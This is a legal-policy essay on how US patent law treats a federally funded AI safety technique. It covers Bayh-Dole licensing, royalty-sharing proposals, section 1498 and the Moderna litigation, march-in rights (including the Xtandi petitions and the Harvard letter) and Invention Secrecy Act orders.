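Ordinary federal grants for AI safety research use the standard patent terms by default. The National Science Foundation (NSF) puts the standard clause in all its research funding agreements unless it decides that a different one is warranted. A university with an NSF grant to study cheating by language models therefore normally has the same patent rights as one with a grant to study soil. Small businesses have similar rights. NSF's *Rules and Regulations* says that they own their intellectual property but have to register it in a federal database. NSF may change some of its award rules. It was consulting on revisions in August 2026, when the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026), which campaigns to preserve the Act, submitted comments.

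NSF is also trying other transaction agreements through its X-Labs solicitation, which offers them to full-time research teams that build new platform technologies. If NSF funded a safety laboratory this way, it could write open licensing into the agreement without first having to determine that exceptional circumstances exist.

The Department of Energy has published more detailed terms for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The programme is not mainly about safety, but its terms show what an American agency is prepared to put in an AI research agreement. Under the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), each award combines one of two sets of patent terms with one of two sets of data terms, "open" or "proprietary". For one of the patent options, the department chose the standard Bayh-Dole clause with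 small changes, including the manufacturing requirement from 2021, although the Act does not apply to these agreements.

A separate sample agreement covers joint work with the department's laboratories. Its most open version requires both sides to put an open-source copyright licence on everything they generate, including a model's code and trained parameters. The same document also gives the outside partner an option to negotiate an exclusive licence on the laboratory's inventions. If the laboratory had invented the training step, outsiders might be free to copy the code but still need the partner's permission to run it. The two sides could avoid this problem by picking an open-source licence that includes permission to use related patents, as some do.

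Under another of the sample terms, the recipient may not license a project's results to foreign-controlled organisations for two years after the project ends without the department's approval. The restriction does not apply to a free licence to the general public. A recipient could therefore release a technique to everyone, including rivals, but could not license it to a French company without approval. The term makes some sense as a way to keep commercial benefits at home, but it would not control capability spillover, because it exempts the kind of release that spreads a technique furthest.

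### The proposal to share patent revenue

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. IPWatchdog's *Government Taking a Cut of University Royalties Would Threaten Bayh-Dole's ROI* (2025) quotes his complaint to the news site Axios that universities and scientists get the patents while the government gets "Zero". Lutnick compared this to paying for an entire business and receiving no share in it, and said the government's half would help pay for Social Security.

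Critics doubt that taking a share of university royalties would raise much money. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America's Innovation Engine* (2025) points out that most university licensing offices already run at a loss. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated that the government collects 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would get from half of all university royalties. C4IP fears that any added uncertainty would deter companies from licensing early-stage inventions, many of which are already hard to license. Most of these critics represent people who benefit from the present system, but their argument about the sums is strong. If Ezell's estimate is even roughly right, the revenue would make no visible difference to Social Security.

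Under the Senate's version of the Bayh-Dole bill, the government would have recovered some money from very profitable inventions, but the final law left this out. However, a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor must send the Treasury 15% of any net royalties above 5% of the laboratory's annual budget. The share was 75% until Congress cut it in 2011.

The proposal has some defenders. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*, suggest that a carefully designed share might strengthen innovation and patent enforcement. Woodson prefers to charge the companies that use the inventions, and only once they succeed. A startup would pay nothing until it had recovered its costs, then perhaps 5–10% of its net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the government's investment, and about 20% of profits if it became a blockbuster.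 For example, if the government had put in $2 million and wanted three times its money back, a startup paying 5% would have to earn $120 million in profit to repay it. This seems less likely than a flat 50% to deter early investors, but somebody would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from one federally funded invention, which would be very hard if the invention were one step in training a large AI model.

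The economist Dean Baker, replying to Woodson in Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (2026), agrees that the Act needs reform but rejects a government share. He would have the public pay for drug development through the end of clinical trials, so that new drugs could be sold as cheap generics from the start. His argument may apply even better to safety techniques, since a government could pay for most of the necessary testing at far lower cost than the later stages of drug development and then let everyone use the result.

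Lutnick's 50% share still appears to be only a proposal for universities in general. It would be hard to impose through ordinary grants, because the Act requires universities to spend their remaining royalties on research or education. Commerce has gone further where it can negotiate. Under NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026), a call for chip research that uses other transactions, applicants may have to give the department shares in their company, patent licences or part of their revenue. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) describes this as a departure from earlier chip programmes. The call excludes AI work with no direct connection to chips, so few safety projects would qualify.

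In July 2026 the Commerce Department said it would take equity in seven technology companies in return for funding (Nitzberg 2026, *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition*). New York City has adopted a version of the idea for universities. In October it gave New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum laboratory under a model that includes a share of revenue (Custer 2026, *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*). The Bayh-Dole Act doesn't limit what a city can ask for in return for its own money.

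A revenue share could discourage wide use of a safety technique. If the university licenses its training step to everyone for free, the government's half of the royalties is zero. An agency that expected income from its grants would have a reason to prefer a paying licensee, and the highest bidder might be a developer that wanted to keep the cheaper training to itself.

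## What the government may use without permission: its licence and section 1498

Even if the university sold one developer exclusive rights in the training step, the federal government could still use it. The Bayh-Dole Act gives the government a free licence to any subject invention that the university keeps. A much older law, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, lets the government use anything covered by a US patent, whoever paid for the research, but it has to compensate the owner. Neither power helps private AI developers much.

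### The government-use licence

The licence is one sentence of the Act, reprinted in *35 USC 202*, and nearly every phrase affects what an agency could do with the training step.

| Phrase | Effect on the training step |
|---|---|
| "nonexclusive" | The university can license other people too. If it gives one company exclusive rights, the government's licence continues alongside them. |
| "nontransferrable" | The agency can't sell or give its licence to a developer or a foreign government. |
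| "irrevocable" | The university can't withdraw the licence after a quarrel with the agency. |
| "paid-up" | The government owes no royalties, however many models it trains. |
| "practice or have practiced" | Federal staff can use the step themselves or have a contractor use it for them. |
| "for or on behalf of the United States" | The use has to be the government's, though not necessarily that of the agency that paid for the research. |
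| "throughout the world" | The licence also applies to any foreign patents on the step. |

An agency can write further rights into the grant when it needs them to meet an international agreement, for example if the United States had promised to share safety techniques with an ally.

The licence can cover an invention that was first shown to work before the institutions involved signed a contract to share the federal grant. In *University of South Florida Board of Trustees v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2024), the university had a patent on mice bred to develop signs of Alzheimer's disease unusually early, and sued because the Jackson Laboratory was producing and using such mice for the government. The two inventors had moved to the Mayo Clinic, which held a federal grant for the project, while colleagues in Florida went on examining the mice. In April 1997, the Florida colleagues' tests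 first showed that the mice worked as intended. Mayo and the university signed a contract to share the grant seven months later. The trial court found that the two institutions already had an unwritten understanding that the grant would pay, and that this was enough to make the mice a subject invention. The Federal Circuit upheld the judgment, so the government owed nothing.

AI researchers also collaborate across universities before signing any agreement. If a colleague at another university ran the first successful test of the training step, expecting the group's grant to cover the cost, the government could well have its licence.

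A developer that trains a chatbot for paying customers is working for itself, so it needs the university's permission. Selling to the government doesn't necessarily remove that need. Northwestern University has sued Moderna over patents on the particles in Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna failed to escape the suit by pointing to the university's licence to the government, which was Moderna's customer.

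### Section 1498

Congress passed the first version of section 1498 in 1910 so that patent owners could claim money when the government used their inventions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) explains that Congress changed the law to protect contractors in 1918, after the Supreme Court held earlier that year that a patent owner could still sue a shipbuilder that was making destroyers for the Navy during a war.

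If the government uses a US patent without a licence, the patent's owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner can't get an injunction (a court order to stop) or the triple damages that courts sometimes award against private infringers. The same rule protects a contractor if its use is "for the Government" and the government has authorised or consented to it. In February 2026, for instance, the Federal Circuit held that section 1498 protected AeroVironment in a suit over the Mars helicopter it had developed for NASA (Knobbe Martens, *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined*, 2026).

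The government does not need to rely on section 1498 where it already has a licence. The University of South Florida sued under that section and lost because the government had a Bayh-Dole licence. Section 1498 matters more for patents from outside the grant. If the step depended on the university's older scoring method, an agency could use both but would have to pay for the scoring method. Unlike the licence, section 1498 applies only to US patents.

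### Arbutus and Genevant v. Moderna

A vaccine case now before the Federal Circuit concerns how broadly "for the Government" applies. In August 2020 the US Army agreed to buy Covid-19 vaccine from Moderna, and in the contract the government consented to the use of any patented invention needed for the work. Moderna supplied just over 500 million doses for about $8.2 billion. Arbutus and its licensee Genevant sued Moderna in 2022 over patents on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fat particles that carry the vaccine's genetic material into cells. Moderna answered that, under section 1498, they should have sued the United States instead.

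Joshua Wolson, the trial judge, rejected most of this defence on February 2, 2026. In his opinion, which Arbutus Biopharma's *Form 8-K* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that the government had consented. But, citing a 1901 dictionary, he read "for the Government" to mean that the government itself must be the intended recipient. He relied on Larson v. United States (1992), in which the government had paid for splints and casts for patients in federal programmes, and the court held that medical care benefits the patient, not the government. Wolson held that section 1498 covered direct infringement claims over the about six million doses that went to federal employees, because he treated those doses like the phones and staples the government buys for its employees. Moderna itself had to defend the claims over the other 494 million doses, which went to the public.

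Moderna settled in March, days before the trial. IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $950 million, and $1.3 billion more if it loses its appeal on section 1498. The second payment is about $2.63 for each dose that went to the public, and each dose was priced at roughly $16.40. If the Federal Circuit decides the section covers only some of those doses, the companies will adjust the payment in proportion, according to ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026).

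The government has sided with Moderna, although a win for Moderna would leave the United States as the only defendant for those doses. It mainly argues that "for" refers to benefit. The statute covers the "use" of an invention as well as its manufacture, and a use has no recipient, so Wolson's definition fits manufacture but not use. The Justice Department adds that if the Army had made the vaccine itself, section 1498 would have covered every dose, whoever received it. It also cites an earlier case in which privately run Federal Reserve Banks used software to catch fraudulent Treasury cheques. The Federal Circuit held that this use was for the government, even though the Treasury hadn't signed the contract and didn't run the software.

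The point about "use" seems to me the strongest of these. It also matters most for AI, because a developer uses a training method and never delivers it to anyone. The government's warning about injunctions is weaker in this case. According to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna fronts $950M to settle yearslong COVID patent litigation with Genevant, Arbutus*, the patent owners said from the start that they wanted a royalty and did not intend to stop the vaccine.

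On the other side, Northwestern University (2026) argues in its own case that the beneficiaries of the public doses were the American people. AIPLA (2026), an association of patent lawyers, stresses that consent and "for the Government" are separate tests. Wolson made a similar point. If a public benefit were enough, a court could infer that benefit whenever the government consented, and the second test would be redundant.

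The Federal Circuit heard the appeal in November 2026. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* reports that one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine work wasn't for the government, a mildly encouraging sign for Moderna. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Arbutus and Genevant have also sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, so they may still recover something for the public doses if Moderna wins.

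### An agency uses the step on its own models

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs trains a model to sort medical records and wants the model to cheat less. The department's staff, and a company it hires to do the training, can use the group's step for free under the government-use licence. Wolson's ruling shouldn't change this, because the department itself receives the model.

Agencies often buy access to a commercial model instead. If a developer used the patented step to train a model for all its customers and the department subscribed a year later, the training was for the developer's own business. Courts have held that an incidental benefit to the government is not enough for section 1498, and the licence's wording suggests a similar limit, so the university could probably sue the developer. An agency that wants to protect its supplier should use the contract to order the training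 and consent to the use of the patent.

### A rule that every developer must adopt the step

If a regulator required every large AI developer to use the step, the government-use licence probably wouldn't protect them, because a company that trains its own product to comply with the law isn't normally acting on behalf of the United States. It is less clear whether section 1498 would protect them, and there are precedents on both sides.

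The Justice Department describes an offshore drilling company that leased its rights from the government and needed official approval for how it installed its platforms. Its drilling was not "for the Government", because drilling wasn't a governmental function that the government had asked or required it to perform. An AI developer that needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model seems to be in much the same position.

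In IRIS v. Japan Airlines (2014), however, the Federal Circuit reached the opposite result. Federal law required airlines to check passengers' passports, and IRIS claimed that Japan Airlines infringed its patent by processing electronic passports. The court held that section 1498 protected the airline because it couldn't obey the law without the alleged infringement and because the checks helped the government secure the border.

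If a rule required developers to use the group's step, the case would be fairly close to IRIS, since no developer could obey the rule without using the patent. The case would be much less like IRIS if the rule only required developers to halve the rate of cheating, because they could do that by some other method. Even if the rule required the step, a court would have to decide whether safer commercial models benefit the government itself or only the public. This is close to the question in the Moderna appeal, so a broad win for Moderna would make it easier to protect developers in this way.

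The Treasury would then have to pay for every developer's use of the step. The government might argue that it owed nothing because its free licence also covered developers acting for the United States. No court seems to have ruled on this for an AI mandate. If the argument succeeded, the university would get nothing from anyone, even if it had already sold an exclusive licence on the assumption that developers would have to pay.

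### Code, data and know-how

Both powers stop the university from blocking the government's use of the method, but neither requires the university to hand over its code, data or know-how. An agency might therefore have the legal right to use the training step but only the patent to work from.

Section 1498 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, has a parallel rule for copyright. If the government copies code without permission, the owner can claim money only from the United States. This helps an agency only if it already has the code. The Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs had a licence for a program called TETRA that allowed a single backup copy, and the National Law Review reports that the government made thousands. A trial court awarded the owner, 4DD, $12.7 million. *Federal Circuit Vacate $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) explains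 that the Federal Circuit threw out the award in July 2026, partly because the trial court had made errors in calculating it. 4DD has asked the court to reconsider.

The compensation can be very small. In another case, the Navy installed a company's software on more than 429,000 computers, having paid for far fewer, and owed about 36 cents per computer. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages* (2025) reports that the company, Bitmanagement, asked for $85 million and got $154,400, because the court based the award on how much the Navy had used the software, not on how many copies it had made.

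The terms of the grant can give an agency further rights. Under the federal grant rules, reprinted by the U.S. Department of Energy (2019), the university may own the copyright in code it writes with grant money, but the agency keeps a free and permanent right to reproduce, publish or otherwise use the work for federal purposes. The same rules let the government obtain data produced under the grant, which would probably include the group's examples of cheating. They don't cover know-how that nobody has written down.

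In defence contracts, the government's rights in software usually depend on who paid to develop it. Under the Defense Department's standard clauses, the government gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely with its money. If it shared the costs with the developer, it can use the software for government purposes, but for a period, normally five years, it can't let companies use it commercially. If the developer paid for everything, the government gets much narrower rights, and for commercial software it generally accepts the seller's ordinary licence. A large AI company that built its training software with its own money would therefore give up few rights in it by accepting a defence contract.

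Newer rules for buying AI mostly protect the government's own data. Under White House budget office memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, agencies must address ownership and intellectual property in their AI contracts, and vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. This restriction doesn't give the agency the vendor's training methods. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators as scrambling to adapt to shifting requirements on data ownership as contractors adopt generative AI.

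An agency funding the invented step could go further by borrowing the open-source term from the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission agreements and adding a list of what the group must deliver, including its data and a written record of the settings it tried. The agency would need to do this before signing the grant, because afterwards the group could refuse or ask for more money.

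## March-in rights: the Xtandi petitions and the Harvard review

The government's free licence doesn't help a rival developer that wants to use the training step in its own products but can't get the university's permission. The Bayh-Dole Act has a separate power for this, called march-in, that lets the agency that funded an invention require its owner to license it to others. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that no agency had used the power in 45 years, despite several petitions, and none appears to have used it since.

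### The four conditions

An agency can march in against the university, anyone who has bought the patent, or an exclusive licensee. It can order them to license a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms, which need not be free, and if they refuse it can grant the licence itself. Under the statute, reprinted in govinfo's *March-in rights*, the agency must first find that this is necessary for one of four reasons:

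1. *Practical application.* The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to use in a particular field, and probably won't within a reasonable time.
2. *Health or safety.* The owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
3. *Public use.* Federal regulations set requirements for public use, and the owner and its licensees do not reasonably meet them.
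4. *US manufacturing.* A company with exclusive US rights has not promised to make the resulting products substantially in the United States, or has broken that promise, and the agency has not waived the requirement.

Most of the argument has been about the practical-application condition. eCFR's *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms* defines practical application of a method as using it so that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". Neither the statute nor the definition mentions price, so people disagree about whether a very high price makes the terms unreasonable.

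### The procedure

The steps below come from eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*. The last column counts days from the agency's first letter if everyone uses all the time allowed. The rules set no time limit for fact-finding, so the count includes an assumed six months for it.

| Step | Time limit | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The agency writes to the university and asks for an informal consultation | 30 days to respond | 30 |
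| The agency starts a formal proceeding or drops the matter | 120 days after the consultation | 150 |
| The university objects to the formal notice | 30 days after receiving it | 180 |
| An official investigates, if the university genuinely disputes the facts | None (six months assumed) | 360 |
| Both sides comment on the findings and the head of the agency decides | 90 days after fact-finding or oral argument, whichever is later | 450 |
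| The university petitions the Court of Federal Claims | 60 days after the decision | 510 |

The formal notice must explain the facts behind the proposed march-in and name the fields of use in which the agency might require licences. During fact-finding the university can bring lawyers, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The public can't attend any part about how the owner is using the invention. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline for its decision, the proceeding lapses and the agency can't march in later on the same facts and reasons.

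Agencies may add their own procedures. The National Science Foundation might well have funded the training step. Its general counsel sets up a fact-finding panel from across the foundation and then makes the decision, according to FindLaw's *Exercise of march-in rights*.

Under the statute, an appeal suspends an agency's march-in decision only if the decision rests on the practical-application or public-use condition. Congress apparently wanted decisions about health, safety and domestic manufacturing to take effect at once. But the regulation suspends every decision against the owner until all appeals are over, so an agency that marched in to meet an urgent safety need would have to wait for the courts.

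Only the owner, the inventor and others whose rights the decision harms can appeal, so a company or patient group whose march-in request is refused has no right of appeal under the Act.

### The Xtandi petitions

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles invented Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US Army. Astellas and Pfizer sell it in the United States for several times what it costs in other rich countries. In January 2016 two campaign groups, Knowledge Ecology International and the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment, asked NIH to let other companies make cheaper copies, either through march-in or under the government's free licence. The list price was then about $129,000 a year. Biolyse Pharma, a Canadian manufacturer, offered to supply the drug for $3 a pill, or $4,380 a year at four pills a day.

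NIH refused that June, noting that doctors could readily prescribe Xtandi and that nobody had shown a shortage. Prostate cancer patients filed a new petition in November 2021, and NIH refused again in March 2023, saying the drug was widely available. It added that a march-in proceeding would not be an effective way to lower the price, given how long it would take and how little of the patent's life remained.

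NIH did not rule out considering price, but in practice it treated a drug's benefits as having reached the public if patients could buy it, whatever the price. Its second reason is a little awkward, because NIH itself had used up 16 months of the patent's life answering the petition.

The petitioners had a reasonable textual argument, since price is normally one of the terms of a sale. Their opponents can cite a 2002 letter in which the Act's two main sponsors, Birch Bayh and Robert Dole, said they had not intended the government to set the prices of resulting products. But the letter is weak evidence of what Congress meant, because they wrote it 22 years after the law passed.

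Petitioners have also failed under the health-or-safety condition, even during a shortage. In 2010 patients with Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder, asked NIH to march in after contamination at a factory cut supplies of the drug Fabrazyme. NIH refused because a second manufacturer would have needed years of testing and regulatory approval, and the shortage was expected to end before then.

### The 2023 draft guidance

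On the day of the second Xtandi refusal, the government announced that it would work out when agencies could take price into account. New Bayh-Dole regulations came out three days later. A January 2021 draft would have barred march-in based only on a company's pricing decisions, but the final version left this out.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published draft guidance on march-in rights in December 2023. Under the draft, an agency would ask whether the Act covered the invention, whether one of the four conditions applied, and whether march-in would serve the Act's wider aims. It could treat the practical-application condition as met if "the price or other terms" on which the public could get the product were unreasonable. Under the health-or-safety condition, it could ask whether a company was exploiting a health or safety need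 in order to charge an extreme price.

The draft covered every kind of technology, which alarmed people well outside the drug industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, warned in 2024 that the plan would threaten American dominance in quantum computing. The Biden administration never finalised the draft. The Bayh-Dole Coalition asked President Trump in March 2025 to reverse it, but the American Institute of Physics reported that October that his administration had not done so. The draft seems to have been neither finalised nor reversed since.

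Withdrawing the draft might not change much. It was never binding, and an agency could still try to rely on price under the words "reasonable terms", though it would then have to persuade the Court of Federal Claims.

### The letter to Harvard

The most serious threat to use march-in so far had nothing to do with drug prices. On August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, that the department was starting the process against the university's patents. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) lists the three failures he alleged:

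- Harvard had not disclosed inventions and elected title to them on time.
- It had not given the required preference to US industry.
- It had not taken effective steps to bring inventions into practical use.

Lutnick demanded a list of every patent Harvard had obtained from federally funded research and proof that the university had complied with the Act. The deadline was September 5, four weeks after the letter, as the law firm WSGR noted in *Department of Commerce Initiates Bayh-Dole Compliance Review* (2025).

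The letter combined two powers: march-in, which forces a patent's owner to grant licences, and taking title, which transfers ownership to the government. Late disclosure is a ground only for taking title, while the other two allegations match the manufacturing and practical-application conditions for march-in. Until 2018 an agency had to demand title within 60 days of learning about a missed deadline. The Commerce Department removed that limit during Trump's first term, so a university can now lose its patent years after a lapse under a recent grant.

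Taking title to the patents also raises a constitutional question, which the law firm MBHB discusses in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The government could argue that Harvard agreed to these terms when it accepted the grants, and that enforcing a condition of a grant isn't a taking. That argument seems fairly good if Harvard missed a deadline, but poor if it didn't.

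Lutnick's plan also faced a procedural problem, because the Act gives the march-in power to the agency that funded the invention. NIH, which is not part of the Commerce Department, pays for most of Harvard's federally funded research. Commerce could therefore act alone only on inventions that its own bureaus, such as NIST, had funded.

The order of events was also odd. Before an agency starts a march-in proceeding, it must tell the owner what information it has and ask for an informal consultation. Lutnick wrote that the process had already begun, though his letter could generously be read as that request. A formal notice must also set out facts and fields of use, which the department could hardly do before it knew which patents Harvard had. Harvard held more than 5,800 patents in 2024. Not all came from federal grants, but the department would have to make its case for each invention separately.

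When an agency demands title to an invention, it must give its reasons in writing. The university can appeal to the head of the agency, with fact-finding if the two sides disagree about what happened.

Higher Ed Dive reported that Harvard had pushed back against the allegations, but AIP reported in October 2025 that the university had not issued a response. There is no public sign that the department has since granted a licence on a Harvard patent, taken title to one, or formally closed the review.

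In the larger dispute over Harvard's funding, the government asked an appeals court in October 2026 to overturn a ruling that had restored nearly $2.7 billion in research grants, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The government's lawyer argued that only the Court of Federal Claims could decide disputes over terminated grants. Harvard would also go to the Court of Federal Claims to challenge a march-in.

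### Arguments over the power

Supporters of march-in see it as a check on companies that profit from public research without serving the public. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, told Higher Ed Dive that an agency could use it in a major health crisis, or to bring in competing manufacturers and lower prices. The possibility of march-in may also make patent owners behave better, even if the agency never uses it.

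Opponents worry that companies will pay less for exclusive rights to university patents if an agency can have those patents licensed to rivals. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the board of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, said acting on the Harvard threat would make it riskier to license any federally funded university technology.

It is hard to measure how much march-in deters companies from licensing inventions, because agencies have never used the power. Companies have licensed university inventions since 1980 even though the statute allows march-in, which suggests that the power's mere existence doesn't deter many of them. But they may have been relying on agencies to keep refusing march-in petitions. The first completed march-in would be a much better test, and its effect would probably depend on whether the agency had a narrow and convincing reason.

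The Harvard letter is an example of the third possible use of march-in power, as political pressure. *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (Harvard Magazine, 2026) describes how the university rejected the administration's demands for oversight of its hiring, admissions and governance in April 2025. The government then used many kinds of federal power against it, and the patent letter came four months after the rejection. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, said the administration had set out no legal theory and that its motive was clearly political. She also doubted that the move would hurt Harvard much, since many universities make no money from patents.

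Mendoza, who wants agencies to use march-in more often, agreed with opponents of march-in that the letter looked like an abuse. He would have accepted a specific complaint, such as a shortage of a drug that depended on a Harvard patent. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) also asked for even-handed enforcement. Neither objected to the government checking whether universities obey the Act.

Other universities still took notice of the Harvard review. In JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, lawyers advised them to audit their records before the government asked. Such audits may improve compliance, but a university that fears losing patents over its politics might also file fewer of them.

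### Would a withheld safety technique qualify?

Suppose the university patents the training step and gives one AI developer an exclusive licence. The developer refuses to share it, and a rival asks the agency to march in.

The practical-application condition fits well if the developer has shelved the step, perhaps because it bought the licence only to keep the step from competitors, since nobody is using the invention and the public gets nothing from it. It fits badly if the developer trains its own chatbot with the step and sells access to the public. Although the rival is shut out, the test is whether the public gets the benefits, and the developer's customers already have a more honest model, much as patients could already buy Xtandi.

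The condition applies to each field of use separately, which may offer a way around this. If the developer used the step only in coding models, the agency could require licences for medical chatbots alone, and the developer would keep its advantage in coding.

The health-or-safety condition seems to fit, and the statute does not define "safety" or limit it to medicine. The agency would still have to show a real need that current licensees were not meeting. It would want evidence that models from other developers were causing harm by cheating, that the step would reduce the harm, and that those developers had no equally good method of their own. Showing that the step halved the rate of cheating in laboratory tests might not be enough. The Fabrazyme petition failed because a drug maker needs years to bring a copy to market. The agency would avoid that problem, since a rival developer could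 probably use the step in its next training run.

If a regulation required developers to use the step, the public-use condition would be the easiest to meet, because the agency could cite the regulation and identify the developers that could not comply without a licence.

The manufacturing condition might give an agency a ground for march-in unrelated to safety. A company with exclusive US rights must promise that any products it makes using the invention will be manufactured substantially in the United States. It is unclear whether training a model counts as manufacturing a product. If it does, and the university left the promise out of the licence, the agency would have a ground for march-in.

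March-in would not affect most of the safety techniques that AI companies develop with their own money, because the Act covers only federally funded inventions. Even for the training step, a compulsory licence would not include code, data or know-how, and nor would the government's own licence. If the group had kept the step secret and never filed for a patent, the rival might not know what the licence allowed it to do.

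### How long it would take

Under the table's assumptions, the agency would decide about 15 months (450 days) after its first letter. The university or its licensee could then challenge the decision in the Court of Federal Claims and, if it lost, appeal to the Federal Circuit. Two rounds of litigation could easily add two years, and the regulation would suspend the march-in licence throughout.

An agency in a hurry could move faster by consulting the university in the first week and issuing a formal notice the next day. If the university did not dispute the facts, the agency might decide within two months. But a licensee with a valuable monopoly would have good reason to dispute the facts and to appeal.

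Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so by the end of a three-year case they would have replaced the models that first made the training step important, and they might also have found better ways to stop cheating. Some techniques last much longer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers first applied to deep neural networks in 2017, is still widely used. But the agency would have to guess at the start whether the step would still matter three years later, and NIH's answer on Xtandi suggests that a cautious agency would cite the delay as a reason not to begin.

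The Commerce Department could shorten the wait without going to Congress. It could amend the regulation so that decisions on health or safety grounds took effect during an appeal, as the statute already allows. For a new grant, the funding agency could avoid the need for march-in by requiring open licensing in the grant's terms.

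## Secrecy orders: the Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets an agency have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, whereas march-in spreads an invention further than its owner wants. Congress allowed such secrecy orders in both world wars, and during the second the government also took out secret patents on nuclear inventions. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Congress then made the power permanent because the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime orders and released whatever they covered.

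The Act could apply to the university group's training step, but only if somebody files a patent application on it.

### From application to secrecy order

The Patent Office screens every application for inventions whose disclosure might harm national security, using a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified, so an AI researcher can't look up whether a technique is on it. The 1971 edition, which campaigners obtained through a freedom-of-information request, includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out almost everything below the broad headings.

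The next step depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets a lower standard. The commissioner of patents must issue the order if the head of the interested agency believes that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security.

If the government has no property interest in the invention, the commissioner first decides whether disclosure might be detrimental. If so, the commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies, which include the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. If one of them concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental, the commissioner again has no choice but to impose a secrecy order.

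It is unclear which test would apply to the training step, because the section doesn't define "property interest". The university would own the patent, but the government would have its free licence under the Bayh-Dole Act. If that licence counts as a property interest, the agency that paid for the research could demand an order merely because disclosure might do harm. The wording doesn't seem to require that agency to be a defence agency.

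Both tests concern only national security. In 2012 the Patent Office asked the public whether it should also hold back applications that could harm the country's economic security, according to *Invention Secrecy*, the Federation of American Scientists' archive of documents on the Act. Congress has not added economic security as a ground. An agency worried about capability spillover would therefore have to argue that cheaper or more reliable AI training would help a foreign military or intelligence service. That argument is plausible, and no judge would review it before the order took effect.

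### What an order forbids

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes the three types of order the commissioner can issue. The last column comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reprints USPTO's statistics.

| Type of order | What the inventor may still do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for foreign filing in certain countries | Use and share the technical details widely, but not in a way that would amount to an illegal export | 145 |
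| Permit for disclosing classified information | Share the details only as the rules for classified material allow | 103 |
| General secrecy order | Disclose nothing without permission | 108 |

The first type could suit a government that wanted its country's developers to use a safety technique first. The inventor could show the training step to American companies for legitimate business purposes but couldn't publish it.

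Examiners normally keep working on an application under a secrecy order until it is ready for approval, then stop. The patent office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order lasts. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* section, anyone who knows of the order and deliberately discloses the invention without permission can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The office may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses all claims against the government over it.

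An order lasts one year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency confirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a presidentially declared national emergency, an order can stay in force without renewal. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 over the Korean War kept secrecy orders in force for almost three decades.

An inventor can ask USPTO to lift an order or allow a particular disclosure. USPTO forwards the request to the defence agency for a decision, so the agency that wanted the order effectively decides whether to keep it. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit a disclosure, although more than 6,000 orders are in force.

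### Compensation

The owner of an invention under a secrecy order can claim compensation for the harm the order caused and for any government use of the invention. The right begins once the patent office says it would approve the application without the order, which can take years. DeepMind, for example, still faced an obviousness rejection more than six years after it applied for a patent.

The agency that requested the order first tries to settle. If it can't, the U.S. Code lets it pay up to 75% of what it considers fair compensation, and the owner can sue for more. For example, an agency that put the university's loss at $400,000 could pay up to $300,000, and the university could sue for the rest. An owner who made no claim to the agency can sue in the Court of Federal Claims once the patent is issued.

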